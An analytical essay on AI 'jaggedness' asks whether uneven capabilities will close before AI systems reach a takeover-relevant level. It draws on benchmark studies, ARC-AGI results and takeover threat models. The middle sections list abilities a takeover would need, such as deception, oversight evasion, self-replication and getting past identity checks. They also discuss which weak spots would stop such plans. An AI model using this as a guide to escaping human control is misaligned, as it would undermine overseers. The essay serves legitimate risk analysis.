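# Will AI's capability gaps close before AI systems could take over?

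## What are capability gaps, and which abilities would an AI takeover need?

The artificial intelligence systems of 2026 do some things better than any living person but do badly at others that most adults find easy. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. A capability gap, or weak spot, is a task or ability at which a system does much worse than its performance elsewhere would suggest. Such gaps bear on the debate about whether AI systems could take over, meaning that they would gain lasting control over the course of events against the will of humanity. A gap that persists might leave a system unable to take over, or it might be in an ability that a takeover doesn't require.

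Two publications from late November 2026 give an idea of the spread. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the result as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

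On 24 November, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presented a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, but several models from different companies got it wrong.

The contrast is real, but the choice of questions exaggerates it a little. Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed in the spring of 2026, and they kept only those where a failure would look absurd. Even so, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. When one success in four attempts was enough, all five scored 100%. So the best models mostly had the ability to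 answer the questions but lacked the reliability to do so consistently.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this observation before the term existed. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was far easier to make computers play draughts at an adult level than to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Seeing and moving are the product of hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, so people do them without effort and don't notice how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so it feels hard to people even though it takes comparatively little computation.

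Moravec's paradox still fits some capability gaps, as the mugs suggest, but not all of them. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could pick up complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple sums. Nothing in Moravec's account would have led anyone to expect this, since arithmetic is the oldest strength of computers.

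The current name comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. Some consultants did 18 tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new shoe, which GPT-4 was good at. Graders rated the work of those who had GPT-4 over 40% better than the work of those who didn't. Other consultants got a business case that required them to compare interview notes with a spreadsheet, which the researchers chose because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve that case correctly than those without it.

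GPT-4 is long obsolete and the frontier has moved, but the finding that skilled professionals could not see where it ran has lasted. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* explains why the frontier is called jagged. Among tasks that seem about equally hard to people, some are well within the models' abilities, some are at the edge, and some are beyond them. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, explains why this is surprising. In people, one skill often predicts similar skills, so we expect someone who can prove theorems to be able to count mugs, but the same inference fails for AI systems.

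Jaggedness is therefore a comparison with people, and Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind have defined a way to calculate it. For each task, they subtract the human average μ from the model's score x and divide by σ, the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people differ. The result, z = (x − μ)/σ, is the number of human standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the human average. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all the tasks, so a system equally far above people at everything, or equally far below, has a J of zero. Average human performance also has a J of zero by definition, although people would score very low at ten-digit multiplication on any scale that took computers as the norm.

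Morris and colleagues give an example with two tasks, which are far too few to rate a model, and they offer the numbers only as an illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, scored 1.99 standard deviations above expert humans on competition mathematics and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives a J of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above both baselines, by 2.29 and 0.47, for a J of 0.91. The newer model's visual reasoning was thus 1.8 standard deviations weaker than its mathematics but still better than the human average. For a takeover, the comparison with people matters more than the comparison with the model's other abilities, because people would be the ones resisting.

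Morris and colleagues cap every z-score in the index to stop extreme scores from swamping the rest. They set the cap at three in their example and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Because of the cap, the index cannot register unevenness that lies wholly above it, where much of a superhuman system's unevenness might be. For example, a system that beat people by four standard deviations at one task and by four hundred at another would come out perfectly smooth.

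### Which abilities a takeover would need

Writers on AI takeover do not all mean exactly the same event. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence whose advisers were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It uses the wider term "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A program that copied itself around the internet and that nobody could delete might qualify, even if it controlled nothing else. Takeover as defined above requires more than this.

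Ability alone would not produce either one. Bengio and colleagues list two further conditions: a propensity to use the abilities against human control, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so. Capability gaps mainly affect the first condition, ability. A system meets that condition at the takeover-relevant capability level, the level and mix of abilities at which it, or many copies of it, would have a real chance of taking over if it tried.

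What mix? The best-known early answer is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which names six "superpowers", each a strategically important kind of task at which a system might greatly excel:

- intelligence amplification, or making AI systems (itself included) more intelligent;
- strategising, which includes reaching distant goals against intelligent opposition;
- social manipulation, which could win human helpers or talk a system past its gatekeepers;
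- hacking, which could yield stolen computing power and money;
- technology research, which could yield weapons and surveillance;
- economic productivity, which earns the wealth that buys influence.

On Bostrom's account, a full superintelligence would have all six abilities. But each is an advantage by itself, and he argued that a system with the first could use it to acquire the others.

Carlsmith's condition is looser about which skills a system needs but stricter about how it uses them. "Advanced capability" means outperforming the best people at "some set of tasks" that give a great deal of power to whoever does them very well. The examples are scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Because the condition requires only some such tasks, a system could be mediocre at half of these and still qualify. Whatever its other skills, the system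 must also meet two further requirements. It must make and carry out plans based on models of the world (agentic planning), and those models must represent with reasonable accuracy what gaining and keeping power over people would bring about (strategic awareness).

A system that meets all three conditions might still be unable to take over. Carlsmith's argument also needs a later premise, that power-seeking scales up to the disempowerment of humanity. Carlsmith states that premise "in aggregate", so the abilities could be spread over many systems, with one system's strength covering another's weakness. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the broader picture of AI as a rival to humanity may require a fuller automation of human thinking than "advanced capability" implies. This concern is reasonable, since humans did not come to dominate other species by excelling at one profession.

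The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead starts from what an AI would need to escape supervision. Bengio and colleagues name seven abilities and call the list non-exhaustive. The first is agentic capabilities, which means acting autonomously, using tools, delegating, and reaching goals despite obstacles. The next three are deception, persuasion, and theory of mind, which here means inferring what people believe and want. Situational awareness is the ability to use information about oneself and one's circumstances, such as the fact that one is being tested. Oversight evasion means getting round or disabling monitoring. Autonomous replication and adaptation means creating and maintaining copies or variants of oneself.

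Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about exactly which combination of abilities loss of control would require, and at what level, but that an AI system would need to use several of them together, in sequence, over long periods and in real-world environments. In February 2026 they judged that the systems of the time could not combine abilities to this degree. The companies have since replaced those models.

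Of the three lists, only Bengio and colleagues' requires a broad range of abilities, and even its seven cover a small part of what people can do. An AI could start with just one of Bostrom's superpowers, while Carlsmith requires a few unspecified powerful skills, plus planning and a sound understanding of power. An AI could have every ability on all three lists and still have several of current models' most obvious weaknesses, such as trouble counting mugs.

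An AI takeover may still need a broad range of abilities, because an agent (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and reacting to results) has to deal with whatever obstacles turn up. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that tries to replicate itself. It has to rent computing power, and to do that it may have to pass an identity check, which the models they reviewed could not do reliably. A person would consider that check a trivial part of the plan, but failing it can stop the whole plan if there is no other way to proceed. Whether an AI attempting a takeover could always avoid such obstacles, or get people to clear them, is disputed.

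### How small errors add up

Long plans have a second problem, which would exist even for a system with no pronounced weak spot at all. Suppose that a plan has twenty steps, that each succeeds 95% of the time, that the outcomes are independent, and that one uncaught error ruins the whole. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 36%. In general, n steps with success rate p succeed together with probability pⁿ, which falls quickly as plans get longer:

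| Success rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a hundred-step plan about one time in three. Cutting its error rate per step to a tenth would let it complete plans about ten times as long with the same odds, so a seemingly small gain in accuracy can make success likely on plans that would otherwise almost certainly fail.

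The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that no error is caught. If the system notices nine in ten of its mistakes and can redo those steps, the twenty-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time, even though first-try accuracy is still 95% per step. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. One of Rubinstein's checks covered the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) on which its theorems depend, and found no errors. If each had carried even a one-in-a-million chance of an undetected mistake, the whole would have had only about a 23% chance of being sound. Claude did not need to be that accurate, because Lean rejects faulty steps, which can then be rewritten.

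Most of the abilities on the takeover lists have no such checker. Nothing confirms that a lie has worked, and a system cannot start over after a mistake that alerts a security team. Bengio and colleagues also reported that, at the start of 2026, leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows and failed more often as tasks got longer.

The other doubtful assumption is that steps fail independently. A plan in which nineteen steps always succeed and one succeeds 36% of the time has the same overall odds as a plan with twenty steps at 95%, and a higher average success rate per step, almost 97%. Checking and retrying can fix scattered errors. But if the single weak step reflects something the model cannot do, rather than bad luck, neither retrying nor running more copies will help. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents running on the same underlying model may fail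 in the same places. Most people learn what a model can do from average benchmark scores, which would not distinguish the two cases.

It is easy to confuse the question of whether and how soon the gaps will close as AI systems improve with the question of whether any remaining gaps would protect people. Toner suspects that AI will stay jagged, but insists that this is consistent with AI becoming better than people at most or all things in the long run, and with great disruption before then. If a model still miscounted steaming mugs in 2035, that would partly answer the first question, but it would make people safer only if a takeover required that ability.

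## Does unevenness shrink as models grow?

The gaps might close without anyone trying to close them. Since GPT-3, developers have improved language models partly by training larger ones on more data with more computing power ("compute"), which tends to raise scores on many tests at once. The jaggedness index J also fell from 1.50 to 0.91 in one generation between the two Gemini models compared earlier. This seems to show the profile evening out, but J can fall as easily because of the tests as because of the model.

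### What a falling index can hide

The mathematics test was the 2025 AIME, a 15-question American school competition. Human entrants answered 6.24 questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 13.2 correctly, a z-score of (13.2 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. The visual test was ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. People averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's 41% is a z-score of −1.02. With two tasks, the J that Morris and colleagues calculate is always half the distance between the z-scores, which here is half of 3.01, or about 1.5.

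Gemini 3 Pro got 14.25 questions right and 75% of the puzzles, and the distance shrank to 1.82. Nearly all of the change came from the puzzles, where the model's z-score rose by 1.49, against 0.30 in mathematics. Mathematics had little room left to rise. Full marks on the AIME are only 2.50 standard deviations above the entrants' average, and full marks on ARC-AGI-1 are 1.57 above the average for people. A model that got everything right on both would have a J of 0.47, even if its mathematical and visual abilities were very unequal on harder questions. So once a model was near full marks on one test, any big improvement on the other was bound to lower J.

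The choice of tasks matters just as much. If there had been a third test on which both models scored two standard deviations below people, J would have been 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, so jaggedness would have risen slightly instead of falling sharply.

Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last, but they leave measuring real models to later research. They suggest that more training data might make a model's capabilities more even, while training towards specific goals might make them less even, but they don't test this.

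### One number predicts most benchmark scores

Much larger collections of results exist, though nobody gathered them to measure jaggedness. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put together 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). That is about a fifth of the possible pairs, because developers rarely run an old model on a new test or the reverse. To fill in the picture, Ho and colleagues assumed that each model m has a single capability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

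expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a much weaker one close to 0%, and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope sets how fast the score rises in between. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark make the two comparable, which explains the name "Rosetta Stone".

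Using one number per model, the curve accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The research group Epoch AI, where three of the five authors work, uses the same formula for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025.

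A single capability can still produce uneven scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, where scores rise gradually with capability, and ARC-AGI, where they rise steeply. A model at 140 on the index should get 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should get 59% and 72%. The model's apparent weakness shifts from ARC-AGI to WeirdML, even though the example assumes it has only one ability, which improved.

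Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible explanations for why a single number summarizes benchmark scores so well. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" case, there are many separate abilities, and scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. If the deep case holds, the gaps can close mostly through scale, whereas in the contingent case someone has to fund the work to close each one.

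The post slightly favours the contingent case. Its evidence is a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum, with positive weights on everything, captures about half of the variation. The second barely stands out from noise, but it has positive weights on work as a computer-using agent and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, whose developer had concentrated on coding agents. If all abilities rose together, that focus should have improved the models' mathematics as well.

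Claude's mathematics has since partly caught up. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), the two most recent Claude models scored within one index point of the mathematics result their general score would predict. The improvement may have generalised from coding, or Anthropic may have worked on mathematics directly. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

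Benchmarks can also agree simply because newer models beat older ones at most things. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order. Tests of different kinds agreed almost as well as tests of the same kind (0.68 against 0.79). But models released years apart will come out in the same order on almost any test, so a correlation of this sort would appear whether or not unevenness was shrinking. The number of factors that researchers find also depends on the tests and models they include. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023, one of which found three factors and the other only one.

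### Why a common factor is compatible with weak spots

Even if one common factor perfectly explained the models' scores, that would not show that AI is becoming less jagged, because jaggedness is unevenness relative to people and the index only compares models with one another. If every model struggles with a task that any child can do, the fitting procedure assigns the task a high difficulty, D, and the curve still fits well, so the fit does not reveal the weakness.

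Suppose that test A has a difficulty of 145 and test B, which people find no harder than A, has a difficulty of 155. Give both a slope of 0.2, close to that of ARC-AGI. The formula then yields:

| Capability | Score on A | Score on B | Difference | Failures on B per failure on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 2.7 |
| 160 | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 5.7 |
| 170 | 99.3% | 95% | 4 points | 7.1 |

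Whether the unevenness has shrunk depends on the unit. The gap between A and B has almost vanished in percentage points, but the number of failures on B for each failure on A has grown from fewer than three to about seven. In index points, B has stayed ten points harder than A throughout. There is no neutral way to choose between these units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a good y-axis, meaning a scale on which one more unit always stands for the same amount of improvement. People who disagree about whether AI is getting less jagged may therefore be looking at the same data.

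Whether an AI system could take over depends more on how often it fails at necessary steps than on any of these differences. If further growth cuts failures at one such step from 5% to 0.1%, that step is mostly no longer an obstacle, even if the system's best skill has become a hundred times more reliable.

The formula also implies that a weak spot is temporary, because every score eventually approaches 100%. Test B reaches each level ten index points after test A, and how long that takes depends on the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that pace, ten points take under nine months. Models without such training gained 6 points a year, and at that pace ten points would take 20 months.

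But this follows from assuming that each model has a single capability, so it isn't evidence that every gap closes. Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering can't settle the question either. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method rescales each of them to the level of the general index, so they can't show whether the two skills have improved at the same rate.

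### The same profile at different heights

A more direct test is to measure several abilities in weak and strong models and see whether the strong models' abilities are more even. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, did roughly this for six systems from Google and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. They assembled 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demanded of 18 mental abilities. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged those that tended to occur together, which left eight. They then used each system's right and wrong answers to estimate how high a level of each ability it could handle.

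The systems differed a good deal in overall capability, but their profiles had what Prunty and colleagues call a "remarkably similar" shape. Scores varied much more between abilities than between systems. On their logarithmic scale, knowledge of facts averaged 5.6, and social understanding and language about 4. Planning and mentally simulating actions averaged 2.0, reasoning about how to use objects 1.2, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight 0.3.

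Better models have the same relative strengths and weaknesses as weaker ones, but at a higher overall level. This is what one would expect if a common factor raised all capabilities without evening them out. One would also expect it if all developers train their models on similar data with similar methods.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, is a partial exception. It scored 4.25 on planning, while the runner-up, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 2.37. Both Gemini 3 models were also well ahead of the others in combining information and controlling their own reasoning, while models differed relatively little in knowledge and language. The strongest models therefore gained most where the others were weak, and one of the gaps partly closed. The two largest gaps, which involve physical objects, remained among Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest abilities.

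The estimated gaps between abilities are less reliable than they look. Prunty and colleagues defined the demand levels separately for each ability, so a 4 in planning and a 4 in language needn't be equally demanding, and the size of a gap between two abilities has no fixed meaning. The study also has no human baseline. The raw scores were much closer together than the estimates. The systems averaged 46% on questions that involved hidden objects and 65% on those that involved social understanding, the lowest and highest of the eight averages. The rest of the contrast comes from the statistical model, which had the most trouble separating the abilities that came out weakest. Nearly all the questions were text, so they test only indirectly whether a system can keep track of a hidden object. Comparisons between systems on the same ability are safer, and they show that the strongest systems gained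 on some abilities while some weaknesses persisted. It is unclear whether size produced those gains, because the newer Gemini models also differ from the older one in how Google trained them.

### Gans's model of scattered knowledge

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), offers an explanation of how average performance could keep improving while the surprises continue. Gans places all possible questions along a line, with similar questions close together. The correct answer is a number that varies along the line as a random path (Brownian motion). Between two questions a distance d apart, the answer changes by a random amount with variance d. Neighbouring questions thus have similar answers, but the path is rough, and one answer becomes less useful for predicting others the further away they are.

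The AI knows the exact answer at certain points, which lie scattered at random along the line with an average of λ points per unit of length. Everywhere else it makes the best possible guess by drawing a straight line between the two nearest known points. If those are at a and b, the expected squared error at a question x between them is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a).

In a space of length L, the error is zero at both ends, rises to L/4 in the middle, and averages L/6. The AI therefore answers questions in wide spaces worse on average, and wide spaces also contain more questions.

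Gans illustrates the first effect with a bridge that has a 2-metre span and an 8-metre span. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the way on the short span and 80% on the long one, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers find buses more crowded than the bus company's averages suggest.

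With randomly scattered points, the effect is exactly a factor of two. The average space between neighbouring points is 1/λ. The expected distance from a random question to the next known point on its right is also 1/λ, because the points are independent and so this distance doesn't depend on how far back the previous point lies. The same holds on the left, so the space around a random question has an expected length of 2/λ, twice the average. Multiplying by 1/6 gives an average error of 1/(3λ).

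Gans treats scaling as an increase in λ, the density of known points. Doubling λ halves the average error and makes no single answer worse. But the relative spread of the spaces between points stays the same, because doubling the density is like shrinking the map by half. The standard deviation of their lengths always equals the mean. At every scale, 5% of the spaces are more than three times the average length, and these contain 20% of the questions.

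Gans concludes that jaggedness survives scaling, and in relative terms it does. The same assumptions give a very different result if "wide" means a fixed width:

| Density of known points | Average error | Questions in spaces over 3 times the current average | Questions in spaces over 3 times the original average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Doubled | 50% | 20% | 1.7% |
| Quadrupled | 25% | 20% | 0.008% |

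The third column shows the jaggedness that never goes away. The last column is closer to what a takeover would depend on, if some tasks require a certain accuracy and nothing beyond it. Gaps of a given size disappear far faster than the average error falls.

If people are looking for the weakest point, as defenders against a takeover might, the right test is the widest space rather than a random question. Among 1,000 spaces, the widest should be about 7.5 times the average. Doubling the density creates 2,000 spaces, and the widest should then be about 8.2 times the new average, or 4.1 times the old one. The widest space therefore shrinks, but a little more slowly than the average, so it stands out more.

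### What the model leaves out

Real knowledge is spread unevenly. Developers have an enormous amount of text about programming and very little about, say, how a particular warehouse deals with a jammed conveyor belt. Gans mentions that if the density of known points varied from place to place, some regions would stay hard even at large scale. If one region starts with a hundredth of the usual density and density grows by the same factor everywhere, that region's average error stays a hundred times higher than usual. A region that starts with no known points gains none, since any multiple of zero is zero.

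Another omission, that many real tasks follow rules, works in the opposite direction. On a random path, a known answer helps only with the questions between it and the next known point. But a model that has learned how to carry digits can add new numbers, however far they are from its training examples. Learning one such rule could let a model answer a whole region of questions at once, which may partly explain why some benchmark scores have jumped suddenly.

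Developers can also aim training at the wide spaces. Gans treats this as a separate lever from scaling and calls it "regularity". The average error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the spaces divided by their mean. Random scattering has a CV of 1. Perfectly even spacing has a CV of 0, so it halves the average error with the same number of points, as one doubling of scale would. It would also remove the unusually wide spaces. In Gans's model, closing holes becomes more valuable relative to adding points at random as the density grows. A developer with a very large model would thus have good reason to stop relying on scale alone, and Epoch AI's post on Claudiness reports heavy spending on specialised training data.

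### What scale alone can be expected to do

Most of the improvement credited to bigger models did not come from size alone. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues studied three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training recipe was the same and only the amount of compute varied. On their original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, multiplying compute by ten added about 0.39. At that rate, getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by scaling alone would have taken roughly 500 times as much compute. The estimate is shaky, since the three families taken separately give figures from about 190 to 6,300 times. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms added around 0.3 a year with no extra compute, more than half of the 0.55 a year by which the best models were improving.

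The same figures give a rough estimate of the compute needed to close a gap. Twenty points on Epoch's index correspond to roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on the original scale, so a task ten points behind would need about ten times the compute to catch up. An increase of that size is expensive but has happened before. The estimate assumes that the weak spot improves with general capability as other tasks do, which the contingent case gives reason to doubt.

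Scale should therefore close many of today's gaps in the sense that matters for a takeover, with failure rates falling until the system does the task at least as well as people. This should happen soonest where training data are plentiful or where a general rule covers the whole area. But a much larger model would probably still be far better at some things than at others, and its weakest abilities would tend to be the ones that were weakest in its predecessors. For tasks that barely appear in the training data, growth alone may do very little, and someone (or some AI system) would have to produce the missing examples.

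## How did long-standing weak spots close between 2024 and 2026?

In the spring of 2024 the best language models did badly at competition mathematics and failed almost completely at abstract visual puzzles. Both weaknesses had persisted through several generations of larger models, and sceptics took the failure on puzzles in particular as a sign that language models lacked something essential. By December 2026 the best systems scored at or near full marks on the tests that had exposed these weaknesses. Growth in model size explains only part of the improvement.

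### From school competitions to open problems

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, and reported that it averaged 11.1 correct answers out of 15 on that year's AIME math exam. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model until then, averaged 1.8. Human entrants average about six, so a single release took OpenAI's models from well below the typical entrant to well above.

OpenAI credited reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training adjusts it towards the reasoning that scored well. With this training, o1 worked through problems at length, switched approaches when one failed, and corrected many of its own mistakes. The average rose further, to 12.5, when o1 tried each question 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer. It reached 13.9 when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers, with no further training of o1 itself.

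The much harder International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems that require full written proofs, for a maximum of 42 points. Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, worth a silver medal, and 35 in 2025, worth a gold, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). By Google DeepMind's account, people had to translate the 2024 problems into the formal language Lean, and the system, which had trained on millions of formal problems, spent up to three days on some of them. The 2025 system, Gemini Deep Think, worked in ordinary language throughout and kept to the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

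In 2026 AI systems moved on from Olympiad problems, which have known answers, to problems that nobody had solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This problem from the 1970s asks whether every network that stays connected when any one link breaks has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists it beside an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. Memorised answers can't explain these results, because nobody had solved the problems before. GPT-4o, which got fewer than two AIME questions right, was released about two and a half years before the Riemann proof.

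### Three generations of abstract puzzles

François Chollet, then a Google researcher, published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each of its grid puzzles has its own rule, so memorizing other puzzles should help little. Chollet argued that language models mostly reapply patterns from their training data, and that larger models would do the same on a larger scale. For years the scores supported this view. They took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, as Chollet noted in a statement quoted by Willison (2024).

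In 2024 Chollet helped launch ARC Prize, a competition with about a million dollars in prize money, to test whether human-level general AI would need new ideas. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Then in December OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing power it scored 87.5%, failing about half as many puzzles. o3 was tested on 100 unpublished puzzles, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes as a check on overfitting (doing well only on material that resembles the training examples).

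The sceptics were right that scale alone would not solve the puzzles. Four years of growth had added five percentage points, and success finally came from a change of method that combined reinforcement learning with much more computation spent on each answer. But o3 was still a language model, so it was wrong to expect that the puzzles would remain unsolved until researchers found a fundamentally different kind of system.

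In March 2025, ARC Prize moved on to ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but made the puzzles harder for AI. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people with no prior training could solve them all. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% target in the results of 4 December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

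Competition entries must run offline on modest hardware, which rules out the strongest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model running on four graphics chips. Several copies of the model, each in its own workspace, write and test short programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent inspects the results and revises the candidate answers. The team also recorded the system's attempts for use as training material, and some of its entries used a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices combined rather than to any single one.

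The main technique, long used in programming, is to test each program on the example grids before submitting an answer. If the program doesn't reproduce them, it is wrong. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes much the same cycle of writing, running and fixing code in a system that beat ARC-AGI-1 in late 2025. As with Lean and the Riemann proof, an easy check made an unreliable solver reliable.

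ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in late March 2026, makes that check harder. It replaces the grids with small turn-based video games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. People can solve every game, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the test. Scores depend on whether the system succeeds and on how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline.

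GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the best models at the time, scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* attributed this to recurring errors of reasoning. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model so good at mathematics and code. Then on 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The same model got both scores but used a different harness each time, meaning the software that gives a model memory, tools and instructions during a task.

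### A missing ability or a missing memory

OpenAI had noticed the effect of the harness in July, when it investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out again what the game was about. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

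OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it uses in its own products. One kept the reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarised the record when it grew too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. (The official 7.8% comes from a different set of games, so it doesn't belong in this comparison.)

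By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's shortfall against that average was therefore 34.7 points under the official harness and 9.7 points with the new settings. On these figures, about 70% of what looked like a missing ability was an ability that the harness had prevented the model from using. OpenAI obviously had an interest in finding this, but ARC Prize's own later tests show a similar effect for other models:

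| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | not reported |

Astra was far better at the games than GPT-5.6 Sol. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% in about two months, and because both models used the same harness, the harness can't explain the gain. News reports often compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those two scores come from different harnesses. The gap between Astra's own two scores shows that the standard harness greatly understated what it could do.

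The amount of reasoning per move mattered much less once the model could keep its earlier thoughts. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Constantin reports that with OpenAI's own context management, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The best run was also cheaper, at roughly $19,000 against $26,000. The model seems to have spent much of its reasoning under the standard harness recovering what it had already worked out.

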